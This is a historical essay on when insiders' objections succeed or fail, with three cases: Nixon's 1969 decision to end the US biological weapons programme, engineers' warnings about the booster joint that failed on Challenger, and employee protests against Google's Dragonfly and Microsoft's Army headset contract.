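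The programme was cheap by military standards. According to meeting minutes reprinted in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014), General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Nixon that agents and delivery systems cost $7 million a year. Research cost roughly another $20 million.

Past spending also did little to reduce future costs. Staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on defence and foreign policy, pointed out in October 1969 that all biological agents decay, so the army had to keep replacing them. It had to replace 16 tons of wheat rust, a crop disease, each year at a cost of $800,000.

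A nuclear plant gets cheaper to finish as the work goes on, which is why objectors at Shoreham needed a stronger case every year. A stockpile that decays is never finished, so the cost of continuing doesn't shrink in this way. Suppose that it costs 10 million a year to maintain and provides security worth 4 million. Stopping then brings a net benefit of 6 million a year, whether the programme is two years old or 25. The main drawback of stopping was losing the ability to restart quickly. Wheeler said that Pine Bluff could begin production in 30 days, but that reopening it after a closure would take two to three years.

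### The same advice in 1966

Insiders had tried to restrict biological weapons under President Johnson and failed. In December 1966 the President's Science Advisory Committee asked Johnson to state publicly that the United States would not use biological weapons first. The committee thought the risks outweighed any military advantage. Nobody had shown it a scenario in which the weapons seemed to have significant value, and its members could not think of one.

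In February 1967 Johnson's science adviser, Donald Hornig, received a petition from more than 5,000 scientists and physicians, most of them outsiders. The signers asked for a White House study of chemical and biological weapons, a promise not to use either first, and an end to the use of chemicals against people and crops in Vietnam. Johnson was interested enough to have his staff look into a statement.

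The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had agreed with the proposed wording but did not want to press it against the objections of the Joint Chiefs, who argued that a public statement would take away options the president should keep. In May 1967 McNamara advised Johnson not to make a statement for the time being, and the proposal lapsed.

The advisers of 1966 asked for much less than Nixon granted three years later. They wanted a promise about first use and did not ask the army to destroy anything. They failed even though the committee had already reached its main conclusion about military value, so it is hard to explain the success of 1969 by the quality of the advice alone.

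### A review in which continuing needed a reason

Nixon took office in January 1969. In February NBC broadcast a programme on chemical weapons, and Congressman Richard McCarthy, who watched it, later said it had shown how little Congress knew about them (CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare). On 30 April the new defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for an immediate review of chemical and biological weapons because he expected growing criticism (Wampler 2001, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*). Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered the study on 28 May.

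The Defense Department was late with its contribution, and Kissinger extended the deadline to 5 October, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The officials running the study gave Nixon four choices: keep a full biological arsenal, keep only the disabling weapons, limit the programme to research for both attack and defence, or limit it to research for defence alone. National Security Council staff noted that keeping a full arsenal would mean expanding the programme. The government had stopped replacing decaying stocks until the review was over.

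Under Johnson, the programme continued by default, so its defenders only had to delay. In 1969 the decision was fully reopened. The agencies had to say which option they supported, and continuing the programme was now one option that needed a justification. Delay also no longer protected the programme, because the agents were decaying and not being replaced. Wheeler remarked that a panel at this level had last considered the subject under President Eisenhower, who left office in 1961.

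The change of government also helped. Laird and Nixon could call the weapons useless without admitting that they had wasted money on them. The public did not think of the programme as Nixon's, although he had been vice-president under Eisenhower, whose administration had loosened the policy on using such weapons. According to Wampler, the day after the announcement Nixon had Kissinger tell White House staff that Johnson could not have achieved this.

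### Who objected

The people who opposed biological weapons had very different relationships to the government.

| Person or group | Status in 1969 | Position on biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| President's Science Advisory Committee | Formal advisers | Give up all offensive work and destroy the stocks |
| Lee DuBridge | Insider, the president's science adviser | Supported the committee |
| Melvin Laird | Insider, head of the department that ran the programme | Renounce the weapons and keep defensive research |
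| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Insiders | Keep the stocks and the ability to make more |
| Matthew Meselson | Former government consultant, writing privately for Kissinger | Give up the weapons |
| The petitioners of 1967 | Mostly outsiders | Promise not to use them first |

None of the main objectors worked on the weapons themselves. The committee finished a new study in the summer of 1969, and DuBridge urged Kissinger on 22 October to follow its recommendations. By then the Defense Department and every other agency except the Joint Chiefs supported research for defence only.

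The National Security Council met on 18 November. Wheeler argued that the weapons were cheap and deterred an enemy from using its own, and that it would be catastrophic to be unable to respond in kind. DuBridge answered that the effects of an attack might take two weeks to appear, and retaliation another two weeks to work. Wheeler then conceded that the Joint Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and said they would like a minimal defensive research programme. Laird later said that biological weapons had no deterrent value.

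Time's *Banning the Germs* reported that Nixon had "rebuffed the generals' argument". He did reject their formal position, but by the end of the meeting Wheeler was hardly defending it, and the secretary of state, William Rogers, observed that there was not much disagreement.

In the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (25 November 1969), Kissinger recorded Nixon's decision to renounce all biological warfare and confine the programme to defensive research. That research could cover offensive uses where defence required it. Nixon also asked Laird how to dispose of the stocks, and supported the aims of a British draft treaty against biological warfare.

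### Meselson's part

Meselson, a Harvard biologist, is the objector most often credited with the decision. He was an insider by 1963, when the government's arms control agency had hired him as a consultant and given him a top secret clearance. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalls visiting Fort Detrick, where a colonel told him that the army made anthrax because it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was a very good reason to stop, because the United States was safer if only rich countries could afford weapons that destroyed cities, and it should not show others how to make them cheaply.

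The committee doubted that the weapons would work well enough to be useful, while Meselson feared what would happen if they worked and spread. Officials could reach the same conclusion from either argument. But when the agency's director took the matter to Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, Bundy replied that he was too busy.

Meselson and Kissinger had become friends at Harvard, which gave Meselson an advantage by 1969 that few objectors have. When they ran into each other at Boston airport, Kissinger asked Meselson what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers. He also gave Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, a novel about a deadly organism from space, which Kissinger later said had made a big impression on Nixon.

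The Meselson CBW Archive lists a letter of 23 June 1969 in which Kissinger thanked Meselson for the book. The letter supports Meselson's memory but also suggests that the book did not prompt the review, which Kissinger had ordered almost four weeks earlier. Meselson's papers probably made Kissinger more confident about a conclusion that other advisers also recommended. Meselson was a borderline insider in 1969 because his papers reached Kissinger through friendship rather than a government post.

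### Why Nixon agreed

Few people defended the weapons because they had little military value. The United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, so having biological weapons of its own added little. Nixon could therefore give them up without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, which Truman's advisers had felt unable to do with the hydrogen bomb in 1949. DuBridge and his colleagues had made a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb and lost. By 1969 the country had a far larger nuclear arsenal, and the defence secretary agreed with them.

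Mauroni thinks the scientists underrated the weapons. He points out that the military had tested delivery systems and shown that they could cover large areas, and he regrets the loss of a deterrent. If he is right, the objectors won partly because the Joint Chiefs argued their case badly or cared too little about it. Whether or not he is right, the weapons' low value cannot fully explain why the programme ended, because the Science Advisory Committee saw no significant value in them in 1966 and the programme continued.

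Public anger explains the timing better. Most of it concerned chemical weapons, especially the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and it was Laird's reason for requesting the review. But Nixon gave up biological weapons, which the military would miss least, and kept the weapons that critics most opposed. He retained a stockpile of lethal chemical weapons for retaliation, as well as the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using.

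Laird also wanted biological and chemical weapons to be treated as separate subjects. He told the meeting that people who opposed biological weapons went on to oppose chemical ones, and that the country was "on the verge of losing" its chemical capability. Renouncing biological weapons would help separate the two, so the decision was partly a concession to protect the chemical programme.

The survival of the chemical programme also shows the limits of new leadership and formal reviews. The new government examined both kinds of weapon in the same study and kept the chemical ones. Wheeler, Laird and DuBridge all thought that chemical weapons deterred an enemy from using its own. A review gives both objectors and supporters of a programme a chance to be heard, and the supporters will often win if they have a strong case.

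Most likely, public criticism led Laird to ask for a review, the review forced a choice, and years of expert advice had left the programme with almost no convinced defenders. The Science Advisory Committee and DuBridge can claim a success, since Nixon did what they asked and the officials who advised him relied on the same reasons. But no single adviser seems to have been indispensable. Laird's support probably mattered most. Because he headed the department running the programme and wanted to end it, other insiders had a much easier task than Szilard or Oppenheimer had.

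### The decision on toxins

Nixon's announcement left unclear whether toxins counted as biological or chemical weapons. Toxins come from living things, but they are chemicals and do not multiply in the body, and a chemist might be able to make them without an organism. If they counted as chemical weapons, the army could keep them. According to Wampler, it had 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of a toxin that disables people.

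Kissinger ordered another review on 31 December. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of making toxins by any method. Laird wanted to give up toxins produced by organisms but allow those made by chemical synthesis, although the United States did not yet know how to make them that way. The State Department wanted to renounce all toxins, and Nixon did so in February 1970.

Statecraft attributes this decision to Meselson alone. He had written Kissinger a paper called "What Policy for Toxins?". In a section on the president's authority and credibility, he quoted a newspaper writer who had asked how the president could "renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism". As Meselson remembers it, Kissinger later told him that this was the only section that mattered to Nixon. Nixon had actually renounced only the first use of nerve gas, but the point about consistency was still a good one, since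 he would have looked insincere if he had given up germs and kept the poisons they make.

The November 1969 announcement had thus committed Nixon to stopping rather than continuing, because breaking a public promise would hurt his reputation. Meselson probably had more influence on the decision about toxins than on the first decision, because he opposed the compromise that Kissinger had recommended and Nixon rejected it. But this account relies on Meselson's own memory of what Kissinger told him, and the State Department had also warned that keeping toxins would look bad.

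### The laboratories, the staff and the stocks

Laird sent Nixon a plan in July 1970 to destroy the agents and weapons, including 220 pounds of anthrax, and to cut biological research from about $20 million a year to $10 million. The army no longer needed its laboratories at Fort Detrick or the plant at Pine Bluff, so Laird proposed transferring both to the government's health department. Nixon had suggested this at the November meeting, saying that moving some of the work "relaxes the scientists". He made Fort Detrick a centre for cancer research, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012).

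Stopping therefore meant losing less than it would have if the buildings and skills had been useful only for weapons. Bill Patrick had worked at Fort Detrick for two decades and headed its product development division. Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001) report in *Germs* that he stayed on to do defensive work. LILCO's reactor had no comparable second use.

In 1972 the United States and more than 100 other countries signed a treaty banning biological weapons, but the Soviet Union continued its programme, and in 1979 an accidental release of anthrax at Sverdlovsk killed people. In 1975 a Senate committee found that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, despite Nixon's order.

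## Engineers' warnings about the Challenger space shuttle, 1977 to 1986

Before every launch of its space shuttle, NASA, the American space agency, was supposed to have contractors certify in writing that their hardware was ready to fly. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted to launch, much as the 1969 review put it on officials who wanted to keep biological weapons. But on the night of 27 January 1986, engineers who opposed a launch came to feel that they had to prove it would fail. The next morning the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The cause was a leak in a booster rocket joint that engineers had been warning about for more than eight years.

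### The joint and the first memos

The shuttle's two boosters were segmented steel cases full of solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each joint between segments. The secondary ring was there to stop any hot gas that got past the primary ring. The designers expected the pressure at ignition to squeeze the joint tighter around both rings.

In September 1977, engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the flight pressure, and the joint opened instead of tightening. Thiokol, the Utah company that designed and built the boosters, pointed out that the joint's sealing rings had leaked only after many cycles of pressure, and thought that careful assembly would prevent leaks in flight. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the contract, disagreed. In October one of them, Leon Ray, wrote that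 leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable" and recommended a redesign. Ray also drafted two memos objecting to the design in stronger terms, which his superior, John Miller, signed in January 1978 and January 1979. The first warned of "catastrophic failure". Neither memo seems to have received a reply, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986).

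These warnings came before the shuttle's first flight, in April 1981, but after the contract, so whether they were early depends on which counts as the point of commitment. NASA had chosen Thiokol in November 1973 for work worth an estimated $800 million, mainly because of its low costs, although the evaluators ranked it last of four bidders on design. By the time of the memos, the factory was already making cases, each of which NASA planned to use up to 20 times. The engineers therefore asked for a new joint only on hardware for later flights and did not recommend grounding the shuttle.

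Marshall's managers kept the design and relied on thin metal shims, and later on thicker rings, to hold the seals tight. Full-scale test firings showed no leaks, which gave them some reason for confidence. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's history of Marshall, adds that the managers trusted Thiokol's engineers, who knew more about solid rockets than Marshall's did. George Hardy, who managed the booster project at the time, later said that Marshall had left most testing until late in development to save money, and had therefore locked itself into one joint design.

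Continued production also discouraged the objectors. Ben Powers, a Marshall engineer, recalled that managers repeatedly turned them down while the factory kept making cases. Eventually, he said, the objectors accepted that the joint would not change and tried to do their best with it.

In 1982 further tests convinced Marshall's managers that Ray and Miller had been right about the secondary ring, which might not seal once the joint opened. The managers reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next flight, and NASA kept flying the same joint.

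By then NASA also had a possible remedy. In May 1982 it had chosen a design for a new lightweight case whose joint had a steel lip to stop it from opening. Marshall's engineers discussed adding the lip to the ordinary steel cases but decided to wait for test results. The first full-scale firing of the lightweight case did not happen until October 1984.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

After most flights, NASA recovered the boosters from the sea and engineers took them apart. The original design allowed for no damage to the O-rings.

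| Flight | What engineers found | How managers responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | They did not raise it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Gas had eroded primary rings in more than one joint | They accepted up to 0.090 inches of erosion, because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory |
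| January 1985, the coldest launch so far | Gas had blown past primary rings, and heat had reached a secondary ring between segments for the first time | They called the risk acceptable |
| April 1985 | In a joint at the nozzle, a primary ring had never sealed, and gas had eroded the secondary ring | Marshall imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. People gradually come to treat abnormal results as normal, usually because nothing terrible has followed from them. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996), she traces the process at NASA from 1981 to 1985.

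Normalization makes it hard to say whether an objector's case gets stronger over time. Each time a shuttle returned safely with a damaged ring, there was new evidence that the joint was unsafe, but the safe landing seemed to show that the damage didn't matter. The landings were weaker evidence than they appeared. If the joint had a 4% chance of destroying the shuttle on every flight, NASA would have had a 38% chance of completing 24 flights without an accident. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, compared the managers' reasoning to Russian roulette.

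### Boisjoly's memo of July 1985

Roger Boisjoly, an O-ring specialist at Thiokol, wrote to Robert Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering, on 31 July 1985, about five weeks after Thiokol discovered the damage from the April flight. Boisjoly warned that if the same failure occurred in a joint between segments, nobody could say whether the joint would hold, and people might die. By then the shuttle had flown 19 times, and NASA had considered it operational for three years.

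In his memo, Boisjoly asked for a team dedicated to solving the problem, but he did not ask NASA to stop flying. On 20 August Lund announced a task force, so Boisjoly got roughly what he had requested, at least on paper.

The day before Lund's announcement, managers from Thiokol and Marshall had briefed NASA headquarters. They recommended faster work on the seals but said the shuttle was safe to fly in the meantime. The permanent changes, including the steel lip, would take 27 months. Marshall had already ordered 72 case segments with the lip. The Rogers Commission later judged the briefing detailed enough for headquarters to have required a correction before the next flight. NASA flew five more missions before Challenger's final flight.

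The task force had only five full-time engineers, out of 2,500 at Thiokol. In October its manager, Robert Ebeling, began a report with "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. *The Challenger Accident* partly blames the contract, under which Thiokol could earn up to 14% of the contract's value for saving money and delivering on time, but at most 1% for its safety record. To get extra money for the redesign, Thiokol would also have had to acknowledge that its original design had failed.

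Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should not ship any more boosters until it had fixed the joint. This went much further than Boisjoly's request, but Ebeling raised it only with other members of the task force. When the Commission asked whether he had voiced his concern, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

The delays also weakened the engineers' case the following January. In a June 1985 test, an O-ring at 50°F had failed to spring back against the metal within ten minutes. Boisjoly had been trying since October to get more such data but still did not have it on the eve of the launch.

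### The teleconference

On 27 January NASA postponed Challenger's launch until the next morning because of high winds. Forecasters expected temperatures as low as 18°F (−8°C) overnight. Ebeling called a meeting of Thiokol's engineers in Utah that afternoon, and they agreed that this was far colder than anything they had experience with. Cold rubber is stiff, so the primary ring might seal too slowly, and by then the joint might have opened too far for the secondary ring to work.

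At 5:45 p.m. Florida time, Thiokol raised the problem with Marshall's managers by telephone and suggested a delay, perhaps only until the following afternoon. The two groups arranged a fuller discussion, which began at 8:45 p.m. and connected Utah, Marshall and the launch site in Florida. The Rogers Commission reconstructed what happened next from testimony.

Thiokol's engineers presented their charts, and Lund, speaking for the company, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest previous flight. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, asked for the view of Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice.

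Hardy, by then a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. At this point the objectors had effectively won, but Mulloy disputed their reading of the data. He also complained that Thiokol was trying to create a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and asked whether the company wanted him to wait until April.

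At about 10:30 p.m. Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer privately, and Thiokol's staff in Utah talked for half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive there, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against launching. Thompson sketched the joint on a notepad, and Boisjoly showed photographs of soot from the cold flight of January 1985. Both stopped when they saw that nobody was persuaded. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth vice-president made the decision without the engineers.

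When the call resumed at about 11 p.m., Kilminster said the evidence was inconclusive and recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Powers, listening at Marshall, had told his boss that he fully supported the engineers, but his boss did not pass this on. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, kept arguing for a delay after the call, and the NASA managers told him it was not his concern.

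Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, around 11:30 p.m. They discussed the weather and the recovery ships but not the O-rings. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning. The Online Ethics Center credits McDonald with telling the Commission that the teleconference had taken place.

### Who had to prove what

Before a flight, Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready. Lund told the Commission that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that nobody could prove it absolutely. Boisjoly and McDonald described the meeting the same way.

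Mulloy denied asking Thiokol to prove that the joint would fail. Marshall's managers said they had asked ordinary, searching questions, and that they needed firm data to overturn a judgement they had relied on since the second flight. Both sides may have described the meeting honestly. If managers treat an earlier approval as settled, anyone who questions it has to prove it wrong, even if nobody has said the rules have changed.

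Shifting the burden of proof can decide the outcome when the evidence is weak. Suppose the evidence is consistent with any chance of failure from 1% to 30%. The launch is off if the contractor has to show that the risk is below 1%, but it goes ahead on the same evidence if the objectors have to show that failure is more likely than not.

Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify the risk. Someone on the call pointed out that gas had got past O-rings on a flight at 75°F, and much of the argument was about how that flight compared with the one at 53°F. After the accident, the Commission compared all 24 flights. The joints between segments had suffered heat damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times.

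The four cold flights also all came after engineers began checking these seals with higher air pressure, which could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings. But even among the 15 flights since that change, such a pattern would arise by chance only about 1 time in 90.

Nobody at NASA or Thiokol had made the comparison. In 1977 the engineers had one surprising test result and more than three years before the first flight. By the 1986 teleconference they had several years of damaged rings to study, but only about 13 hours until the scheduled launch. This resembles the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's harms become clear only after it has become hard to change, except that the first good evidence of danger came while the joint was still fairly easy to change.

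### Two explanations of the launch decision

The Rogers Commission blamed the decision to launch largely on poor communication. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer". Aldrich, the launch director and two other senior officials said they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The Commission thought these officials would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts.

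This account may be too optimistic in suggesting that the objection came in time and only needed a better route to the people in charge. After a fatal accident, officials have an obvious motive to say they would have listened. Reinartz doubted that telling Aldrich would have stopped the launch, because Thiokol and Marshall had already agreed to go ahead.

Some evidence supports the Commission's point about the customer. Thiokol's contract was coming up for renewal, and in December 1985 NASA had published rules for bringing in a second supplier. *The Challenger Accident* notes that this gave Thiokol's managers a reason to please NASA, though Mason said Marshall's comments had hardly affected him. The renewal reopened NASA's choice of supplier, but it may have made Thiokol less willing to support its own objectors.

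Vaughan also suspected at first that managers had knowingly taken risks to keep to a schedule. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that she changed her mind after reading the original documents, which showed that NASA had consistently followed its own decision-making procedures. Engineers had repeatedly made fixes that seemed to work, and managers had come to see the remaining damage as an acceptable risk.

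*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) lists production pressures among the features of NASA's culture that Vaughan thought led to normalization. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of her book, adds that knowledge was scattered among groups that tended towards secrecy. The Commission also described how NASA and Thiokol had accepted more and more damage, so its account differs from hers mainly in emphasis.

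Vaughan's account suggests that engineers needed to object when managers first accepted a damaged ring, before that decision became a precedent. It explains why their objections failed on the eve of the launch better than sunk costs do. Waiting a few hours or days would have been a minor setback, and NASA had already postponed that day's launch because of wind. But a minimum launch temperature of 53°F would have restricted later flights too, and would have cast doubt on a judgement that Marshall had defended for years.

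Normalization explains the earliest failures less well. Ray and Miller objected before the shuttle had flown, so managers had no record of safe flights to reassure them. Successful test firings, trust in Thiokol and the motor cases already in production seem to have mattered more.

February 1985, after the cold flight, may have been the engineers' best chance to prevent another cold launch. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made a leak past the O-rings more likely, but it treated the cold as a freak event and did not ask for a minimum launch temperature. Thiokol could have proposed that limit as a condition for pausing future launches, without holding up one that was hours away. The launch director later said that NASA would not have launched Challenger if its written launch criteria had required at least 53°F.

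After the accident, NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months. It flew again in September 1988 with a joint that had the steel lip, a third O-ring and heaters. The August 1985 plan had already included the lip and a third ring and allowed 27 months for the permanent changes, so the accident did not supply the main ideas for the redesign or speed it up. The accident did make NASA stop flying until the new joint was ready, which neither the Marshall engineers nor Boisjoly had asked for in their memos.

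## Employee protests over Google's censored search engine and Microsoft's Army headset

In November 2018 more than 200 Google employees objected on moral grounds to Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and asked the company in an open letter to cancel it. Three months later a similar number of Microsoft employees wrote a similar letter about their company's contract to supply the US Army with headsets. Google gave up Dragonfly, but Microsoft kept its contract.

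Google had neither announced nor launched Dragonfly when its employees objected, whereas Microsoft's contract was already signed and public. The two protests seem to support the idea that early objections are more likely to succeed, although the projects differed in other ways and the earliest objections to Dragonfly failed.

### Objections while Dragonfly was secret

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and a few other executives began discussing the search engine in 2016, according to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018). Almost everything publicly known about the project's internal history comes from The Intercept, a news site, and most of the employees it interviewed were anonymous. Engineers started building a prototype in early 2017. The app would block searches for terms such as "human rights" and link people's searches to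 their phone numbers.

Google's legal, privacy and security teams normally review every new product before launch. In January 2017, Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had worked at Google for 14 years, was assigned to write Dragonfly's privacy review. The next month, executives told staff that the system would depend on a Chinese partner's data centres, where the government could easily access search records. Zunger warned that people might be interrogated or detained for their searches. Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's Chinese operations, did not think this justified changing the plan.

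Zunger and his colleagues wrote a report of more than a dozen pages. They concluded that China would expect Google to take part in its policing and surveillance, and that Google would find it difficult or impossible to refuse. Zunger planned to present the report to Pichai and other senior managers, who repeatedly postponed the meeting. It took place in late June 2017, but nobody told Zunger or the security team. He left for another company that year and does not know what became of the report.

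Zunger could hardly have objected much earlier. Google had only just begun the prototype, and he had an official role in reviewing it. But few people knew about the project, and managers warned some of them that they could lose their jobs if they discussed it with other colleagues. One employee said the leadership most feared that internal opposition would slow the work. These managers apparently thought objections could succeed if enough people made them.

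By July 2018 the app was nearly ready. The Intercept reported that Google had shown it to Chinese officials and could have launched it within six to nine months. Ben Gomes, the head of search, told engineers to prepare for a launch between January and April 2019. Google still needed Beijing's approval, and the trade war between China and the United States was delaying it.

### The leak and the end of the project

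Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about Dragonfly before The Intercept revealed it in August 2018. One of them, who had moral concerns about the censorship, was a source for the story. The leak was partly an insider's objection, although it went to the press rather than to anyone who could stop the project.

About 1,400 employees soon signed a letter, which Gizmodo printed in *Here's the Letter 1,400 Google Workers Sent Leadership in Protest*. They asked for an ethics review that included ordinary employees, for ombudspeople, and for enough information to decide what they were willing to work on. They did not ask Google to cancel Dragonfly, but Google employees (2018) did in an open letter of 27 November, which they signed with their names and job titles.

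Meanwhile the privacy team had found out how Dragonfly's engineers were building the blacklists. Google owned 265.com, a Chinese web directory that passed its visitors' searches to Baidu, the country's main search engine. The engineers had collected these searches and used them to work out which results China would block. Google's rules required the privacy team to review this kind of analysis, but the team learned of it only from the press.

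Members of the team confronted the executives in charge, who then told the engineers to stop using the data. The Intercept's *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation* (2018) quotes a source who called the data "integral to Dragonfly". The engineers had to use Chinese-language searches from countries such as Malaysia and the United States instead, which were much less useful for learning what people in China look for. Managers moved several groups of engineers to other projects.

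On 11 December Pichai told Congress that Google had no plans "right now" to launch a search engine in China (Fortune, 2018). He said that over 100 people had worked on Dragonfly at one point, though people on the project told The Intercept (2018) that the number was closer to 300. A few days later Caesar Sengupta, an executive leading the project, told its staff that they would move to other budgets.

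Some employees doubted that the work had really stopped. They monitored the project's code and counted about 500 changes in December and more than 400 over the next two months, according to The Intercept (2019). About 100 people were still on Dragonfly's budget. Other employees thought the engineers might just be finishing what they had started. In July 2019 a Google vice-president, Karan Bhatia, told a Senate hearing that the company had "terminated" Dragonfly, according to the transcript that Senator Josh Hawley's office published in *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019). The employees who wrote the November letter had got the cancellation they asked for, though Google did not promise never to try again.

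### Microsoft's headset

In November 2018 Microsoft won a $479 million Army contract for the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS). IVAS would be a version of the company's HoloLens, a headset that displays computer images over the wearer's view of the world. *Microsoft workers protest use of HoloLens headsets for war* (O'Brien, 2019) reported that more than 50 employees signed a letter against the contract on 22 February 2019. They argued that the headset would help soldiers kill and would make battlefields resemble a video game.

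Auganix's *Microsoft employees call on company to end $479 million IVAS contract* (2019) reported that the employees wanted Microsoft to cancel the contract, stop all weapons work and appoint an independent ethics board with power to enforce the policy. The number of signers soon passed 250, according to Task & Purpose's *'We do not want to become war profiteers'*.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, rejected the main demand within days. He said that Microsoft would not withhold technology from elected institutions and that it had been open about its decision. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Responds to HoloLens Military Training Concerns (Update)* (2019) also reports that he said the issue was not what 100 people wanted but "being a responsible corporate citizen in a democracy".

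In 2021 the Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production contract worth up to $22 billion, about 46 times the value of the first contract. Soldiers who tried the headset complained of discomfort, dizziness and nausea, according to Breaking Defense's *Anduril gets green light from Army to take over Microsoft's IVAS project* (2025). Microsoft redesigned it, but in February 2025 asked the Army to let it transfer the contract to Anduril, a weapons company. The Army agreed in April. It also cancelled the redesigned headset's next test and ended production, according to *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* by the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E.

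The Army had spent nearly $2 billion by then. In 2026, GAO, the US government's audit office, reported that nearly 10,000 headsets will go into storage. The Army told Task & Purpose that the first versions were too unreliable and that the redesigned one was too expensive to produce in large numbers. The companies Anduril and Rivet are now building prototypes of a successor (Schere, 2025, *Army awards contracts to Anduril, Rivet for next iteration of IVAS*).

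Microsoft left the headset project six years after its employees objected, and the Army stopped making the headset because it worked badly and cost too much, so the employees cannot claim this as a success. The Army still wants a headset that works. If Microsoft had pulled out in 2019, the Army might have found another supplier sooner. That would have satisfied employees who did not want to build weapons themselves, but not those who wanted to prevent the weapon from existing.

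Soldiers had more influence, because the Army cited their feedback when it explained why it would not issue the headsets, but it made that decision only after buying them. GAO's auditors found that the programme had gone into production with little evidence from realistic tests and that the redesign had not adequately fixed the problems soldiers reported, according to Seck (2026), in *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals*.

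### Why the outcomes differed

One possible explanation is that more people protested at Google. The figures below give some support to this. BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft Employees Are Demanding The Company Cancel Its HoloLens Contract* (2019) is the source for Microsoft's workforce of 130,000.

| Letter | Signers | Share of workforce | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, August 2018 | 1,400 | 1.6% | Ethics review and more information |
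| Google, November 2018 | over 240 | 0.3% | Cancel Dragonfly |
| Microsoft, February 2019 | over 250 | 0.2% | Cancel the Army contract |

Relative to the size of the company, Google's August letter had about eight times as much support as Microsoft's. But Google's November letter, which asked for cancellation as Microsoft's did, was signed by a similar share of employees. The signers of both these letters may have represented many colleagues who were unwilling to give their names in public. Managers may also have cared less about signatures than about losing skilled staff. The Intercept knew of six people who left Google between December 2018 and early March 2019, several of them partly because of Dragonfly.

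The two companies differed much more in the political pressure they faced. Six senators from both parties and 14 human rights groups criticized Dragonfly after the leak. In October 2018, Vice President Mike Pence called on Google to end the project immediately (Gallagher, 2018, *Leaked Transcript of Private Meeting Contradicts Google's Official Story on China*). On the day of the November letter, people protested in eight cities, according to The Intercept (2018). Microsoft's customer was the US government, and American politicians had much less reason to attack a company for equipping American soldiers than for helping China censor its citizens.

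This pressure probably did a lot to end Dragonfly, but insiders deserve some of the credit because the politicians learned about the project from a leak before it launched. One source said that Beaumont ideally wanted most people to find out on launch day. By then Google would have had users in China and an agreement with the Chinese government, and it would have had to give up both to cancel the project.

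Even that might not have saved the project. Google had launched an earlier censored search engine in China in 2006 and withdrawn it in 2010. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, had argued inside the company for leaving because he was uncomfortable with the censorship. His objection was not the only cause, since Google also cited attempts to hack its systems, but it apparently helped to stop a very similar product even though it came after launch.

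The US Army had agreed to pay Microsoft for the headset, whereas the Chinese government had not approved Dragonfly. In his December message, Sengupta reminded staff that managers had said in July, before the leak, that they could not make much progress for the time being. He is unlikely to have invented this, since his readers had presumably heard the original statement. But Google was still preparing to launch at short notice, so the delay alone had not ended the project.

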